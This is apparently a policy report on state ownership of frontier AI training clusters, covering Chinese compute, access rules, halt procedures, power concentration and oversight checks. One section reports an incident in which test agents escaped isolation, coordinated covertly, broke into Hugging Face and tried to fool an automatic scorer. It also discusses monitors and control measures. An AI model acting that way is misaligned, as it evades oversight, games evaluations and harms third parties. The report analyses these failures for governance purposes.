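| DeepSeek | 2,048 Nvidia H800s for its V3 model (2024), and an earlier cluster of 10,000 A100s | Probably DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer |
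| Alibaba | Its own cloud sites, including 213,211 H20s at Zhangbei | Alibaba for much of the work, though which site trained which model is unknown |
| Moonshot | H800s for its Kimi K2 model (2025), with no owner named | Probably a cloud company, perhaps Alibaba, which is a shareholder |
| Zhipu | Large payments to outside suppliers for computing, in its listing documents | Landlords unknown, and some could be state-backed |

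The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek. Its technical report on V3 gives the number of chips and a total of 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to about 57 days. A paper by DeepSeek's engineers describes the earlier cluster. Neither source suggests that DeepSeek rented computing from the state. The V3 figures cover only one model, from December 2024, and leave out the experiments before the final run. DeepSeek may have trained its newer models on quite different machines.

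It is clear who owns Alibaba's sites, but not where the company trains its models. Its Zhangbei site is in Hebei, one of the hub regions, so a private company's site can be part of the state's geographical plan. Some of the training may take place outside China. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba was among the companies training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. A Chinese law that transferred the largest domestic clusters to the state would not apply to those data centres.

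The entries for Moonshot and Zhipu are mostly inference. Both companies could be renting from a private cloud, a state telecom company or a local government's centre, and a single model could have been trained on more than one of these. The public record doesn't show state-backed centres playing a large part in frontier training, but that doesn't mean they play none.

A state that owned only the largest clusters would not have owned the one that trained DeepSeek's V3. That cluster used H800 chips, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s but slower links to other chips, so it had about 2,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2% of the threshold in the American definition of 2023 and 0.4% of a cutoff of 500,000.

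### Idle centres as evidence about public ownership

Opponents of state ownership could cite the 20% to 30% figure as proof that governments run computers badly, and some evidence supports them. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments built without considering real demand because they expected government bodies and state companies to become customers. The Strategist describes provinces competing for prestige and growth, including Shaanxi, which built 22 large data centres although it was not one of the chosen hubs. Xi has asked publicly whether every province needs to develop AI and computing. Officials could get credit for opening a centre and move to another post before anyone knew whether it had enough customers, whereas a private owner would have lost its own money if it had too few.

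But ownership wasn't the only thing that set these centres apart. Many were in remote places with few skilled workers, had poor network connections and used awkward mixtures of chips. A private company running the same centre might have had nearly as much trouble filling it. Private owners also leave machines idle. According to a state institute's research report cited in The Star's *Tech war* (2024), privately held servers used less than 5% of their processors' capacity. Those were ordinary processors, so the figure can't be compared with the one for AI centres, but it suggests that idleness isn't a reliable sign of state ownership.

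Distance probably matters less for AI than the reports suggest. The programme aimed for a delay of at most 20 milliseconds, which Reuters says is needed for uses such as high-frequency trading. Light in fibre covers 2,000 km in about 10 milliseconds, and someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice either delay. Unreliable connections and a lack of suitable chips explain an empty AI centre better than its distance from Shanghai does.

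A fair test would compare public and private centres with similar chips, ages and locations. Nobody seems to have published one.

The Chinese experience is hard to apply to frontier clusters, mainly because the Chinese centres are much smaller. A developer that needs 100,000 chips for one run can't easily rent ten half-empty centres with 20,000 chips each, so splitting the investment among provinces may have left chips idle. A government that bought four huge sites from companies would start with existing customers, but it would have to keep them. At a campus like Paducah's, where equipment costs $14 billion a year to replace, 25% use would waste about $10.5 billion a year.

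China's planning agency, the NDRC, now bars local governments from small computing projects and wants new projects to have a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use before they go ahead. A government that wanted frontier clusters for its own research could sensibly adopt the same rule. The rule would be much less suitable for a government that wanted to hold back dangerous training runs, because officials would be under pressure to approve runs they had doubts about in order to meet the minimum rate of use.

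## Running the facilities: access, safety and concentration of power

The operator of a state-owned frontier cluster has to decide who may train there, in what order and under which safety conditions. Somebody must be able to stop a training run, and somebody else should hear complaints from developers that the operator turns away. The order would matter because a cluster big enough for frontier models would probably have more customers than it could serve, although China's computing centres have mostly had too few.

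Suppose the state owns one cluster of 500,000 H100s, and three companies each want to train a model using 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, each training run takes 58 days on the whole cluster. If the companies take turns, they finish on days 58, 116 and 174, and the first can sell its model for almost four months before the last has one. If each gets a third of the chips, all three finish on day 174. The equal split delays the first two companies without helping the third finish sooner, but no official has to decide which company goes first.

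The operator could also auction the time, which favours the richest company, or ask experts to score proposals. The Energy Department's laboratories already use expert panels to award much of their supercomputer time to outside scientists. AI companies would fight harder over the results than scientists do, because a year's wait could lose them a market to a rival, which is rarely a risk for scientists.

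### One national project or competing tenants

The government could avoid the queue by running a single national project, in which one team trains one main series of models. Alternatively, it could rent time to competing developers. Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safety features for a single project. She takes no position on whether governments should have one, but her paper contains much of the safety case for state operation.

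Part of that case is security, since companies may need government help to keep model weights from foreign states. Another part is that competition discourages companies from pausing at the thresholds set in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it. A single project could adopt one set of thresholds without worrying about domestic rivals. Enforcement would also be simpler because the same officials would see every large run.

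A state that rented its clusters to companies could get many of these benefits by putting every tenant under the same guards and thresholds. If no other site in the country could do frontier training, a company that disliked the rules couldn't avoid them by moving to another domestic site. But tenants would still press for early slots and lenient interpretations of their test results, and each would need protection from the others as well as from foreign spies.

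A single project wouldn't end racing either, because it would still compete with China. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on bad estimates of German and Soviet progress. She therefore wants a separate intelligence office with no stake in faster development. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, compared one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the effects on racing and security unclear, and tentatively opposed centralising because it would concentrate power.

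### Starting, stopping and restarting a run

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any member of the technical staff could halt training at once, much as Toyota's assembly workers can stop the production line. The order would go through a duty officer, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have to justify the halt within about an hour. If a credible concern was still unresolved a few hours later, it would go to the project's board, which would decide whether training could resume. The President could also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the data centre would have no outside connection to carry a remote signal.

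A supermajority of the board would also have to give approval before and after pre-training, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets new permissions. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Nuclear regulators ask reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an advanced AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses.

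At Paducah's replacement costs, each idle day during a pause would waste about $38 million. A board that answered to the department paying for the chips would face pressure to approve doubtful runs, so she wants Congress to give the board its own legal authority.

One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five expert members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. On a full board of this kind, three members of one party could form a simple majority, but a two-thirds vote would take four members, including at least one from outside that party. The two-thirds requirement is a weaker safeguard if the President leaves seats empty.

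A facility with tenants would need two changes to this design:

- **Appeals.** Hastings-Woodhouse provides a three-person panel for employees who disagree with a safety decision, but a single project has no outside applicants to refuse. A landlord should give refused companies written reasons by a deadline, a hearing before an independent panel, and access to a court. The panel should be able to order a new decision but not start a run itself, because a wrongful refusal costs a company time, while a wrongful approval may be impossible to undo.
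- **Presidential halts.** In a rented facility, a President could use this power against a company that had offended him. Halts could lapse after, say, seven days unless the board confirmed them.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The best recent evidence about the safety argument comes from OpenAI, a private company. In July 2026 it was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises. The agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found a way to leave one another messages on a message board and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,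 2026).

Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal service that carried the messages, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and a security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the team first noticed the agent.

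| Failure | Would public title alone have prevented it? | What might have |
|---|---|---|
| Agents shared a service that could reach the internet | No, a state contractor could use the same service | Stricter isolation |
| Monitors of the agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests | No | A rule requiring them |
| The May warning did not reach the right leaders | No | A duty to report, and staff with power to stop tests |
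| Tests resumed before anyone understood the problem | No, unless the state also controlled restarts | Independent approval |
| Agents kept trying tasks that may have had no solution | No | Better training, and tasks that agents can safely abandon |

Monitoring would probably have helped most. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although the company ran that test knowing what to look for. OpenAI had also left out the usual safeguards for its public products, because it was measuring what the models could do without them. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when the product's software and instructions were in place. A state laboratory testing how dangerous a model is would have the same reason to switch safeguards off.

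The models' behavior mattered too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes a data centre with no connection to outside networks. This isolation would have made it much harder for the agents to reach Hugging Face, but a regulator could require the same at a private site. State ownership of the training cluster also might not have covered these tests, since testing a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

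Defenders of state operation could blame competition for the missing safeguards. OpenAI's account doesn't list competitive pressure among the causes, though a company might well leave it out. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is similar to Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency brake. OpenAI adopted it without a change of owner, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

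Public ownership might have made the investigation more independent. OpenAI invited METR's team, chose the dates it could examine, and could remove non-public information from the team's report. The team spent six days on site, and OpenAI's planned fixes were outside its scope. METR took no payment, but acknowledges considering how its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Even so, the team corrected the common account of the attack, finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than trying to get the answers.

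*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI still hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Congress could grant that access at private sites too, but a state owner might classify the records.

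### Power in one place

A state that owned the only frontier clusters would get the best models first. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) warns that AI able to automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work could make coups easier. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman didn't know about it while he was Vice President.

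Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from her paper's scope, although she lists an internal coup among the crises a project should plan for. The board she proposes would judge technical safety, while other officials would decide how to use the models. The board therefore could not stop a government from using a technically safe model to watch its opponents.

A few unelected technology companies already hold much of this power, but they compete with one another, and a government can restrain them. If the government owns the clusters and also controls the police and the army, fewer institutions can restrain it. Renting the clusters to several developers preserves some competition, because each developer keeps its own staff and models, but they all depend on the government for access to the largest clusters.

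Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a secret, militarised project would concentrate power and lose public trust. They prefer an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo that would fund many lines of research and help ordinary businesses use AI. Such a programme could still own frontier clusters, so their argument is stronger against secrecy than against public ownership.

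Sastry and colleagues wanted limits on what officials may do, procedures to prevent abuse, and an exemption for small-scale computing. A size cutoff provides that exemption, so a newspaper or an opposition party could run models on its own chips, though those models would probably be weaker than the government's.

### Political favour and slower innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in June 2026 that officials would use a stake in AI companies for political ends, including to influence the output of AI models. He cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special rights to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer was writing about stakes in companies, but a government that owned the training clusters would have similar power over a developer that needed its next slot on one.

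Liccardo (2026) complained in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* that the Pentagon removed Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency installed it on classified networks. If the Pentagon had run the only frontier cluster, it could also have stopped Anthropic from training there. Access rules should therefore list the permitted grounds for refusal, which should not include a company's politics or the lawful opinions its models express.

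Thierer also expects government control to slow innovation. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that officials can pick winners as well as a market does. The cutoff partly addresses this concern, because newcomers could develop their methods on smaller clusters without permission. But they would need the state's approval to use the largest clusters just as they became able to challenge the leading firms, which would have better track records and more contacts.

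The operator could reserve time for newcomers. A tenth of the 500,000-chip cluster could do six runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, one after another. That would help a new company show that its methods work, though it would still need a much larger allocation to catch up.

### Foreign distrust and open investment

Bostrom's main alternative to a national project is open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate the companies. The state could block a dangerous model, but it would promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom thinks this could give the companies and the state something like a veto over each other. He also hopes foreign governments that owned shares would have less reason to race against the project or sabotage it.

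Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than nationalisation, since Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, he gives an American national project 0.96 even if every citizen has an equal stake. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. Both are extremely unequal, so this is a weak argument for open investment. The argument about foreign rivals is stronger, although Bostrom accepts that they would probably continue their own projects.

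State-owned clusters and open investment are partly compatible, because foreigners could hold shares in the companies that rent the clusters. But those shares would be worth less if the American government could refuse the companies access. Bostrom would also place data centres in several countries to make them harder to seize, whereas the ownership proposal depends on the state being able to take them.

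Foreigners already have reasons for distrust. A June order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, according to an essay by Graylin and Rosenwasser, who think export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Owning the largest training clusters would give the government another way to exclude foreigners.

### Owner, customer and regulator

A state that owns the clusters would also use them and set their safety rules, which creates a conflict of interest. Kalash sees a similar conflict when a government buys shares in AI companies. He would put the shares in a passive fund, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. This would not work as well for clusters, because somebody has to run the machines and decide which jobs they do.

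The government could instead divide the work. One agency would maintain the site and schedule runs under published rules, an independent board would approve each run, and the Defense Department would apply for time like any other customer. Congress dealt with a similar conflict at the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, when it split the agency and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A President could still press all of these bodies towards the same decision.

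### Checks and their precedents

| Check | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Split authority over runs | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Its binding power covers civilian reactors, not weapons sites |
| Published access rules | Competitions for supercomputer time | Nobody has tested them on commercial rivals at the frontier |
| Courts | Appeals against licensing decisions | Slow, and judges often defer on national security |
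| Legislative oversight | Inspectors general, whose findings go to Congress | Secrecy can hide the most important facts |
| Outside auditors | Air-crash investigators | They need legal access, which METR lacked |
| Multinational custody | None for frontier computing | Members may disagree or leak secrets |

Splitting authority between the agency that runs the clusters and a separate one that oversees safety has the best precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, so it can bind a state owner. At nuclear weapons sites, the Energy Department must respond to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations but can reject them. If Congress classed frontier clusters as defence facilities and copied that arrangement, their safety board could warn about a dangerous training run but not stop it.

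Inspectors general can demand agency records and investigate whistleblowers' complaints. The Defense Secretary must send Congress the findings of the Pentagon's inspector general twice a year, and a public version must follow within 60 days. A frontier training run takes a few weeks, so a check that reports every six months is better at exposing a pattern of abuse than at preventing a bad run. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, like those Congress created for the bank bailout and the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

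Multinational custody is the least tested option. Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a satellite network, gave countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, but the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival system. CERN shows that countries can run a large scientific facility together, but its research is open, so it has few secrets to protect. Bostrom doubts that an AGI project with staff from all over the world could prevent spying.

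He suggests a technical alternative in which partner countries hold cryptographic keys and a data centre runs only while enough of them send approval. With nine countries and a minimum of four approvals, any six could shut the site down by withholding theirs. Holding a key would not let a country see what the site was training, and the host country would still have the building, the chips and engineers who might find a way to run it without the approvals.
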